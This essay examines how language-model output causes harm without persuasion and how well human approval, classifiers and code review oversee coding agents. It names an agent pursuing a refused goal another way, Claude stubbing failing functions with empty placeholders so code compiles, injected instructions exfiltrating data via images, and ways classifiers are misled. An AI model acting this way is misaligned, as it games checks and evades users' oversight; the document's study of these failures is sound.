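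The incentive arises only if people read forecasts that developers later use for training. Learning to predict existing text gives a language model no such incentive, since its predictions can't change what has already been written. Its answers could still cause a panic by accident.

### Harm that needs no persuasion

Most harmful chat replies that people act on are probably simpler than a self-fulfilling forecast. A tenant asks how long she has to appeal against an eviction, and the model answers 21 days when the limit is 14. She believes the answer and misses the deadline, though the model never had to change her mind. Gwern warned that people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, and he credited Armstrong with the point that a summary may leave out the one drawback the user would care about.

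A user may also already want to do harm. If he asks for a convincing letter to trick pensioners out of their savings, the model doesn't have to persuade him. He reads the letter carefully and corrects any mistakes that would have spoiled the fraud. The formula for harm in chat counts each of these corrections as a catch, but here they make harm to the pensioners more likely. Protection has to come from the model's refusal or from the people who receive the letter.

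Code can contain a flaw that its user never sees. Suppose a shop owner asks a language model for a login page and pastes in the result. The page accepts the right password and rejects wrong ones, so testing it with ordinary passwords reveals no problem. But the code inserts whatever a visitor types directly into a database query, so a stranger who types a fragment of database code can read every customer's address.

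Sometimes no person reads the text. A shop might use a model to label each complaint "refund" or "no refund" and have another program pay out whenever the label is "refund". The model makes no tool calls and produces only one or two words, but if it wrongly outputs "refund", the shop loses money. Yudkowsky made a related point in 2012 when he observed that most software runs without human approval. Computers rearrange their memory without their owners' permission, and trading programs place orders within microseconds.

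A chat window can also act on a model's reply before the user reads it. If it automatically loads images linked in the reply, the user's device contacts the address in each link. Someone who can influence the reply, for example through instructions hidden in a document the model reads, could have private details from the conversation added to an address, so that loading the image sends them out. The user would see a small picture or nothing at all.

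### Invented package names

Programmers build most software partly from *packages*, pieces of code that other people have published for reuse. A single command downloads a package by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If an attacker has registered the invented name, the command downloads and runs the attacker's code.

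*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with naming this attack *slopsquatting*. The attacker asks models many programming questions, collects the package names they invent, and registers some of them. He never has to contact the victim or tamper with the model. Registering a name takes only an email address, and nobody at PyPI or npm inspects a newcomer's first package before it goes public.

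The most recent large measurement is Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026). He put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries that November. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist when they were named, and 2.2% to 3.4% of replies contained at least one invented name.

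A later study repeated one by Spracklen and colleagues, which found in 2024 that commercial models invented an average of 5.2% of the packages they mentioned and open-source models 21.7%. DeepSeek V3.2, the open model in the later study, invented 4.8%, so the 21.7% figure is out of date for leading open models. The best commercial models have hardly improved since 2024. Models released since these tests may do better, and so may agents that look packages up before recommending them. But the tested models may have seen the questions in training, which would make the measured rates too low.

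In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. The models invented names on 0% to 10% of routine prompts, but on 40% to 73% of prompts designed to provoke the mistake.

An invented package name does no harm unless someone registers it. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, 25 appeared in a registry within about six months, and one carried malware. If 2.7% of replies contain an invented name, 1.1% of those names get registered, and one registration in 25 is malicious, then roughly one reply in 84,000 recommends a malicious package. The risk could be much higher, because attackers would choose the names that models invent most often, and Churilov did not inspect most of the registered packages. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so a single registration could reach users of several companies' products.

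Checking that a package exists gives a developer little protection. If it doesn't exist, the check saves her only a failed download. If an attacker has registered it, the check succeeds and may reassure her. To protect herself, she also needs to find out who published the package, when, and whether anyone else uses it. Raj and Sahu's detector similarly checks that a package exists, then examines ten features of its name and registry record for signs of danger.

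### How persuasive models are

Persuasion is still one route to harm, and there is now good evidence that language models are better at it than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. It is a revised version of a June paper, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

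To find people who could compete with the AI, the researchers held a tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited the best, and they recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. The best persuaders could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each human group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
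|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and seen what it would have written in their place. The text introducing the table makes the uncoached group look slightly better than it should, since on a like-for-like calculation the AI led by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

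The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it delivers. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. They changed both together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Either way, a person who gets a long answer at once has more to check and less time between messages to think of objections.

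Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. On average, those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, over three times the 6.6 pence increase among those who talked to professional canvassers.

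These results make the AI-box argument more plausible, but they fall far short of showing that a model could talk an ordinary person into harming someone. Most people approve of giving to a children's charity, and the participants were giving away pennies they had just received. A person can change their opinion of a policy by 13 points without doing anything. Someone asked to falsify a safety record, however, has her conscience, her job and the law as reasons to refuse, and she may have time to ask a colleague.

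The effects also faded. Among participants who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading matters less for a harmful act that someone carries out immediately.

Hackenburg and colleagues offered bonuses to the best persuaders and coached the debaters, but neither trained the targets to resist nor rewarded them for resisting. The results therefore don't show how well a forewarned keeper would resist, especially one who stood to lose money by giving in. The experiments also measured average effects, whereas a confined AI would need to persuade only one keeper.

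### What a careful reader can stop

Persuasion is one of several ways text can cause harm. The table assumes that the reader is careful but has no special expertise. It leaves out replies that feed a reader's delusion or despair, where being careful may not help her because the reply affects her judgement.

| Route to harm | Does the model have to persuade anyone? | Can a careful reader stop it? |
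|---|---|---|
| Honest error | No | Often, if she can look up the answer |
| Help for a user who intends harm | No | No, because the reader wants the result |
| Hidden flaw in pasted code | No | Seldom, unless she asks someone with the right skills |
| Invented package that an attacker has registered | No | Yes, if she checks the publisher and history |
| Text that software processes automatically | No | No, because the software acts before she reads it |
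| Self-fulfilling forecast | People must believe it, but it may be true | Seldom, because checking confirms it |
| Manipulation | Yes | Sometimes, especially if she consults someone else |

Karnofsky's argument works best when the person can judge the plan and wants a good outcome. A driver who sees that a Google Maps route is flooded can take another one. The shop owner with the faulty login page could also refuse, but she has no reason to. Someone else may catch the flaw later, such as a maintainer who reviews changes before a software project accepts them.

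Direct execution would also affect the routes differently. If an agent installs packages by itself, nobody has the chance to notice that an unknown publisher released one of them yesterday. An agent that sends the fraudster's letter removes no safeguard on his side, though it could let him reach thousands of pensioners in the time he once needed to reach one.

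## Permission prompts and auto-approve modes in coding agents

When a coding agent has to ask before it installs a package, its user can check the package first. How much that helps depends on what the permission prompt shows and whether the user reads it.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Even a short command can hide its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a file called setup.py. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains, and the prompt doesn't show that code.

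The same paper examines 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that missing or poorly informed user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the action ran with automatic approval, often because the user had switched the prompts off. In 31, the user approved the action from a prompt that contained too little information. A few reports fall into both groups.

When a user refuses a command, the agent may still pursue the same goal another way. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee refused several requests, then watched the agent continue with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit they had tried to set.

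### What each arrangement leaves to the person

A user who is tired of approving the same command can write an allow-rule, which tells the software to run every command that matches a pattern without asking. A rule for a program that formats code lets the agent do little without approval, but a rule for every command beginning with "python" lets it do nearly everything, because the agent can write any program in Python and run it.

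Broad allow-rules are common. Anthropic reported in August that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands (instructions to the operating system) by June 2026. It said 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules that were practically as broad. If those are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule allowed nearly any command. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of internal Codex users had the same "python" rule.

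According to Anthropic's August figures, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, where the user can check only the results. About 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

In auto mode, the classifier doesn't check file reads, file searches or edits inside the project folder. The user can review those edits later in the project's version history. Anthropic explained in March that the remaining actions go through two stages. A quick yes-or-no filter comes first and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier reviews the action again, reasoning about it before deciding.

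The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to justify an action. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software goes back to asking the user.

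In auto mode, the user must state the task clearly enough for the classifier to compare actions with it. She can also list the servers and code repositories the classifier should trust. Auto mode sets aside her broadest allow-rules, so a user who had allowed every Python command gets more checking than before.

Codex's Auto-review checks only actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. In the snapshot that Trębacz and colleagues published, it approved 713 of 720 such actions. Of the seven it denied, Codex found safer alternatives for four and asked the user about the other three. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts. Some requests still go directly to the user in this mode, such as those to control an application on the user's computer, according to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*.

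### What an approval rate can show

In March, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the share had reached 97%, a level Anthropic takes as a sign that users are clicking by reflex.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully people review commands, because careful and careless reviewers can have nearly the same rate. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and people refuse a command only when they recognise the danger. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands, someone who caught one dangerous command in ten would approve 99.99%, and someone who never looked would approve 100%.

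Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox, which they present as evidence that it is convenient to use. They establish its safety separately, by testing it on dangerous actions. People who review permission prompts also need to be tested on dangerous actions, separately from how often they approve real requests.

Users who approve 97% of prompts refuse 30 in every 1,000, far more than the one dangerous command in the example. If danger is that rare, most refusals must have other reasons, such as an edit to the wrong file. Such reasons may also partly explain why users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions. A plan contains many choices that a user might want to change, so users would reject more plans than commands even if they read both equally closely. They probably do read plans more closely, as Anthropic believes.

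The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Models may have started proposing fewer bad commands. In a conversation on Willison's blog, a member of the Claude Code team says she read every prompt "extremely carefully" when the product first came out, and often refused. She says she now delegates more because the models have improved. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may instead come from habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work.

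Developers' own accounts give better evidence that they often don't read closely what they approve. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents about seven types of action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

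Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were only slightly less likely than others to often approve some type of action without close review (61% against 67%), a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

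Developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve four types of action without checking them, including destructive commands and access to personal data. The survey relies on volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour, so it can't show how many dangerous commands they missed. The volunteers also don't represent developers in general.

### The study of 1,053 testers

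To measure a catch rate, researchers need to know which commands are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

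The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that they stopped.

People stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, and the classifier missed six of those, so both stopped 137. The classifier alone stopped another 800, which leaves 110 that neither stopped.

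| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With only the testers checking, 910 dangerous commands would have run, nearly eight times the 116 that would have run with only the classifier.

The second column shows how much human review would add to the classifier. People caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people too. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, but the testers would have had to answer every prompt to stop those six more.

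Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation. Testers may also have learned from a long run of harmless commands that objecting was pointless, much as readers need more evidence to suspect a fault when faults are rare. But if testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, some of the decline would reflect a change in who was still being tested.

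Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we can only guess at their sensitivity (*d′*), which measures how well they could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, like Claude Code users in general, their *d′* would be about 0.8. The classifier's would be about 3.9, based on the 0.4% of harmless actions it blocked in March. On those assumptions, the classifier is much better at telling the two apart, and reluctance to object doesn't fully explain the testers' poor performance.

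An automatic check can also make a person's job easier by reducing the number of prompts and raising the share that matter. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, and a classifier blocks eight of them along with 40 (0.4%) of the harmless ones. If a person reviewed only those 48 blocked actions, one in six would be dangerous instead of one in 1,000, so she would have much more reason to read each one. But she would never see the two dangerous actions that the classifier let through.

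### Why a user might do better than a tester

Anthropic sells Claude Code and has commercial reasons to want fewer prompts. In the same announcement, it says that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). Anthropic also designed the experiment and chose which results to publish, and the announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands. The difference between 143 and 937 is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but an independent repeat would be valuable.

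The testers also had nothing at stake, because the project wasn't theirs and they wouldn't have had to answer for a missing database. They may have assumed, correctly, that a command in a test environment couldn't hurt anyone. Developers whose own work is at risk have more reason to read the prompts, although the survey suggests that many still don't.

The classifier has to infer what the user meant, whereas someone doing her own work already knows. In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. It missed 17%, or about nine, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated an instruction to clean up a pull request as consent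 to overwrite the code's shared history.

The user can answer that question from memory, but a tester following someone else's instructions has no intention of her own to compare the command with. Some of the 52 cases were collected because an employee doing their own work had refused the action, though Anthropic doesn't say how many.

In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action. Its August announcement still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. This advice is compatible with the experiment, which tested how people ordinarily click through prompts and didn't ask anyone to concentrate on a single important command. A careful reviewer would have to catch nearly nine in ten to match the classifier's result in that study.

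Some of the evidence for the classifier comes from outside Anthropic. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across those attacks and others that Anthropic had not seen. Anthropic cautions that this is not the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses.

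OpenAI reports similar results for Auto-review, which denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and that it offers no protection against a model that hides its intentions behind harmless-looking requests.

### People do better with clearer prompts

People can do much better than 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 Americans who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. It proposed 18 actions in plain language, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

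People who had to approve every action blocked an average of 59.6% of the seven out-of-bounds actions. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. Their task was easier than the one in the coding study because the prompts described the consequences, more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, and the session was too short for anyone to tire.

In a second group, a model decided which actions to show the participants. It showed them all seven unrequested actions, but they blocked 53.9% of these, slightly less than the group that saw every prompt. Because a person made the final decision, even an automatic check that caught every unrequested action gave incomplete protection.

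Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. In the second group, 84% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have welcomed the call. Yan counts it as a failure because the task didn't include it. In the coding study, by contrast, no sensible user would have wanted the dangerous command.

A third group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, setting each to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant was about to act. When prompted, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions, and the group blocked only about 40% of such actions overall. Yan added some participants to this group without random assignment, but the pattern is familiar, in that people like to keep the decision for themselves and may then approve the action when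 asked.

These results suggest that better prompts could help people provide some of the protection they currently don't. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone. Users could then skim edits that take a second to reverse and focus on permanent deletions.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared outcomes in real use. Its safety systems flag some Claude Code sessions for review, and it had a model regrade flagged sessions from May and June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. The model gave each session two scores. One rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, where deleting rows from a live database, for example, scored 7. The other rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

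Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of an ordinary session, and Anthropic doesn't publish what share of each kind it flagged. Suppose there were 100,000 manual sessions and 100,000 in auto mode. If the safety systems flagged 1% of the manual sessions and 3% of the auto-mode ones, serious harm would have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto-mode sessions. If they flagged 1% of both, the counts would be 63 and 24.

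Users also chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic about its customers, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who normally works in auto mode but checks each tool call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many people do the same, the manual group will contain more of the sessions in which an agent could damage a live system. Serious harm would then be more common in that group even if the people in it were reading carefully.

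Users may not have read much in the manual sessions either. A session can begin in manual mode and still run hundreds of commands without a prompt under a broad allow-rule. Auto mode suspends such rules, so part of its advantage could come from checking commands that nobody had been checking. That would benefit users, but it would be weaker evidence that a classifier is better than someone who reads the prompts.

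A fair comparison would randomly assign willing users to one mode or the other and count serious harms per completed task. Without such a comparison, the 6.3% and 2.4% figures are consistent with auto mode being safer in practice but can't establish it.

### From approving to interrupting

A person who stops approving individual actions may still be supervising the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Manual approval was still the default at the time, so these users had changed the setting themselves.

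Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from checking each action in advance to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. On this view, good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters.

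A single change in how people make corrections could also explain both trends. Someone who approves every action can redirect the agent by refusing a prompt, which the study doesn't count as an interruption. Once she turns the prompts off, she has to interrupt the agent to make the same correction, so her interruptions would increase even if she weren't watching more closely.

Most interruptions seem to be about getting the work done. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions sorted by Claude, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues gave similar reasons. About 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

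Interrupting an agent, like any check that comes after the action, works best when someone can undo what the agent did. Most actions seem to be reversible. In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls by the agents of Anthropic's business customers, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible. At that rate, about two or three of every 300 actions would be irreversible. Prompting the user only for those would be little trouble if software could identify them reliably.

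The other requirement is that somebody is watching. Half of all turns in the February study lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. One engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. He once let an agent work from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. If it had gone wrong at midnight, probably nobody would have noticed until someone read its work in the morning.

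The agent can also hand control back on its own. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic notes that it may not have been stopping at the right moments. An agent working overnight that stops to ask a question avoids continuing on a guess, but it may then sit idle until morning.

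### Watching an agent use manipulative websites

The closest test of whether watching an agent protects people comes from web browsing. Many websites use *dark patterns*, designs that steer visitors towards something they wouldn't otherwise choose, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. Twenty-two people completed eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that clicks through websites, doing the other eight. They could pause or skip the recording to object.

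When people were supervising, the average share of dark patterns they avoided across the 16 sites rose from 72% to about 85%. With pre-ticked boxes and similar defaults, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of 16 tasks, but by their figures avoidance rose in ten, stayed the same in four and fell in two. Each percentage is based on about a dozen people or fewer, so the differences for single sites are unreliable.

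Much of the supervisors' success in avoiding dark patterns may be due to Operator itself. In an earlier phase of the study, it avoided 11 of the 16 patterns without supervision. On those sites, supervisors mostly just had to let the recording continue, and they avoided the pattern 98% of the time.

On the other five sites, Operator stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so the outcome depended more on the person. Supervisors avoided these patterns 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. Participants nearly always examined an action when Operator asked them to confirm it, and they often ended a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions.

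Participants noticed less on the page, however, when they supervised Operator than when they worked alone. They reported seeing no dark pattern in 66% of cases after supervising, compared with 59% after working alone. Several had looked only at the product Operator selected. One participant accepted its choice of bin bags, then went back to the website and realised that they might be the smaller size. Another said that because the agent had clicked on an item, "I did not even see other ones."

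Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent had made its choices. They could see each click as it happened, but a click on one product doesn't show what the agent passed over or whether it had read the small print. Someone doing her own shopping comes across at least some of that information. A supervisor who sees only the agent's path has to look for it, and must first suspect that something is missing.

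## Code that nobody reads line by line

A developer who lets a coding agent run commands on its own can still read the code it wrote before anyone else uses it. The code first runs on her machine, usually when the agent tests it, and a faulty script might delete her files. Permission prompts and classifiers apply at this stage. Later the code joins the product, where a fault can expose every customer's data. At this stage, software teams have traditionally relied on code review, in which a colleague reads a pull request before the team merges it into the shared code.

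Developers who copied code out of a chat reply had a chance to read it before using it. If a team merges an agent's code without anyone reading it, the code reaches customers through the model's direct action, even if a person clicked the merge button.

### Vibe coding and reviewed code

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post in February 2025. He described accepting every change the model proposed without reading the diffs, which show the changed lines. He pasted error messages back to the model with no comment. He wrote that the code grew beyond his usual comprehension, and that this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

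People soon applied the term "vibe coding" to any programming done with a model. Willison (2025), in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, objected to this wider use. He called it ordinary software development if a developer had reviewed and tested the model's code and could explain it to someone else. His own rule for serious work was to commit no code that he couldn't explain.

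A year later, Willison found the distinction harder to keep. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (2026), he admits that he no longer reviews every line his agents write, even for production systems. He compares this to using an image-resizing service built by another team at a large company. He would read that team's documentation and try the service, and look at its code only if something went wrong.

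He also sees that the comparison fails because Claude Code, unlike the other team, has no professional reputation to protect. Each time unread code turns out to be fine, he becomes more likely to trust the model when it is wrong.

### How much code a person can read

Willison describes developers going from producing 200 lines of code a day to 2,000. People can review that much only if they can read it fast enough and still find faults.

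The best-known figure for code review speed comes from 2,500 reviews at Cisco, which the review-software company Smart Bear analysed in 2006. In CM Crossroads, the company concluded that people should review no more than about 400 to 500 lines an hour, for at most an hour at a time. At 400 lines an hour, reviewing 2,000 lines takes five hours. The figure is a rough guide, because Smart Bear sold the software that Cisco used and judged reviews by the number of defects found per line, so a quick review of simple code with few defects would look careless.

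A project from May 2026 far exceeded any such limit. Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release Claude model to port it, or translate it, from the programming language Zig to another called Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that the original had 535,496 lines excluding comments, and that the port took 11 days with one engineer supervising. At 400 lines an hour, reading that many lines would take

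535,496 ÷ 400 ≈ 1,340 hours, or about 167 eight-hour days.

About 15 people could have read code the length of the original within the 11 days if they had done nothing else for eight hours a day and ignored the advice to stop after an hour. The change that Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines, which would take one person about 2,520 hours to read, or 315 eight-hour days. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and a person would need more than three hours to read that many.

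Sumner compared "a lot of the code" with the Zig original and monitored the agents' output for most of the 11 days, but no one had read every line when he merged it. Willison (2026) called the project an "extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". He uses "agentic engineering" for professional work with coding agents, as distinct from vibe coding.

### What replaced reading in the Bun port

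Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. He then relied on four kinds of check.

The first was the compiler, which turns code into a runnable program and rejects code that breaks the language's rules, such as code that passes text to a function that takes a number. Rust's compiler also rejects many memory errors that Zig's accepts, and it found about 16,000 errors in the translated code, which the agents worked through. But a compiler can't check whether a valid program does the right thing. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the failing functions with empty placeholders, and he had to change the instructions to stop this.

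Bun's existing test suite checked the program's behaviour, with more than 60,000 tests on Linux containing about 1.4 million individual checks. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked on both the Zig and Rust versions. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms, and reports that the agents did not skip or delete any.

Reviewing agents also compared each new file with the Zig original. This can expose differences that no test covers, but it preserves the original's mistakes. At least one error copied from the Zig code later caused crashes.

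Finally, at least two other instances of Claude reviewed each change, with instructions to find reasons it was wrong. In one case, the new code passed a block of memory to another library and freed it while the library was still using it. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewing agent spotted the error.

These checks did not catch everything. Sumner lists 19 known regressions that the port introduced and his team later fixed. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. Rust removes a certain kind of check from the version that users receive, and this check contained an instruction that the program needed, so only the version for developers worked correctly. Someone reading the two files side by side could easily have missed this too.

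A line-by-line reader would have had a better chance of catching another regression. The port used a value that cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the limit. A comment beside the value described it as a stand-in until a later phase of the work, so anyone who read the comment could have asked whether that phase had happened.

By July, the new version had also fixed 128 bugs present in the last Zig release, although some of these fixes came from work after the port. Sumner works for Anthropic, which sells the model. Neither count includes bugs nobody has noticed. The port has at least had heavy use, since Claude Code has run on it since June, and Willison found evidence of this in his own installation.

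| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Code that breaks the language's rules | A valid program that does the wrong thing |
| Tests that already existed | Changes in behaviour that someone thought to test | Situations the tests don't include |
| Tests by the model that wrote the code | Code that doesn't do what the model was aiming for | A misunderstanding shared by the code and the tests |
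| Comparison with the old program | Differences from the old behaviour | Mistakes in the old program |
| Review by another model | Suspicious code that compiles and passes the tests | Faults that both models overlook, and wishes nobody wrote down |

### When the same model writes the tests

Bun was an unusually favourable case because the old program and its tests already showed in detail what the new one had to do. A new feature has no old program or existing tests to be checked against, and the agent that writes the feature often writes the tests too.

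Suppose a shop owner asks a model for a page where customers can view their invoices. The model writes one that displays the invoice whose number appears in the web address. It also writes a test that logs in as a customer, opens her invoice and checks the total. The test passes, but any customer can change the number in the address and read someone else's invoice. The test doesn't catch this because the model that missed the problem in the page also wrote the test.

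A model can also misread a request. If the owner wants free delivery on orders that are over £50 after discounts, but the model checks the total before discounts, the test it writes may contain the same mistake. That test would then fail if someone corrected the code.

Suppose a model gets the requirements wrong for 10 of every 100 features. If someone else writes the tests and makes the same mistake on one of those 10, one faulty feature passes, but eight pass if the same model writes the tests and repeats its mistake on eight. Neither the number of tests nor the share of the code they cover would reveal the difference.

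Developers seem to recognise the problem. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners about how they review code from people and from AI. For AI-written pull requests, 55.2% said that reasoning through critical cases themselves was enough evidence to approve, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. They relied less on test coverage.

A separate reviewing model may help, because it works without the reasoning that led to the first model's mistakes. In the Bun port, however, the writer and the reviewers were all Claude, so they may have missed some of the same problems. Sumner doesn't report how many of the 19 regressions the reviewers had examined and passed.

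### Security flaws in code that works

The invoice page is an example of broken access control. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) found that this was one of the most common kinds of flaw in real applications. They collected 9,041 open-source projects in which AI had made the first contribution and at least 90% of the contributions and lines of code. From these, they randomly chose 200 web applications that were already open to the public.

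AI agents audited each application four times, using two models and two sets of security instructions. Automatic checks and a review by two of the researchers then narrowed the findings to 1,186 flaws, or about six per application. Of the 200 applications, 91% had at least one flaw, and about two thirds of the flaws were high or critical severity. One application, a platform for healthcare providers, exposed a large amount of customer information.

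These applications were running, so their owners had probably seen them work. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found a similar gap between working and secure code in a controlled test, where more than 70% of the agent-written code that functioned correctly had exploitable flaws. Models have improved since then, but Deng and colleagues still found that stronger instructions and better agent software reduced the flaws without eliminating them.

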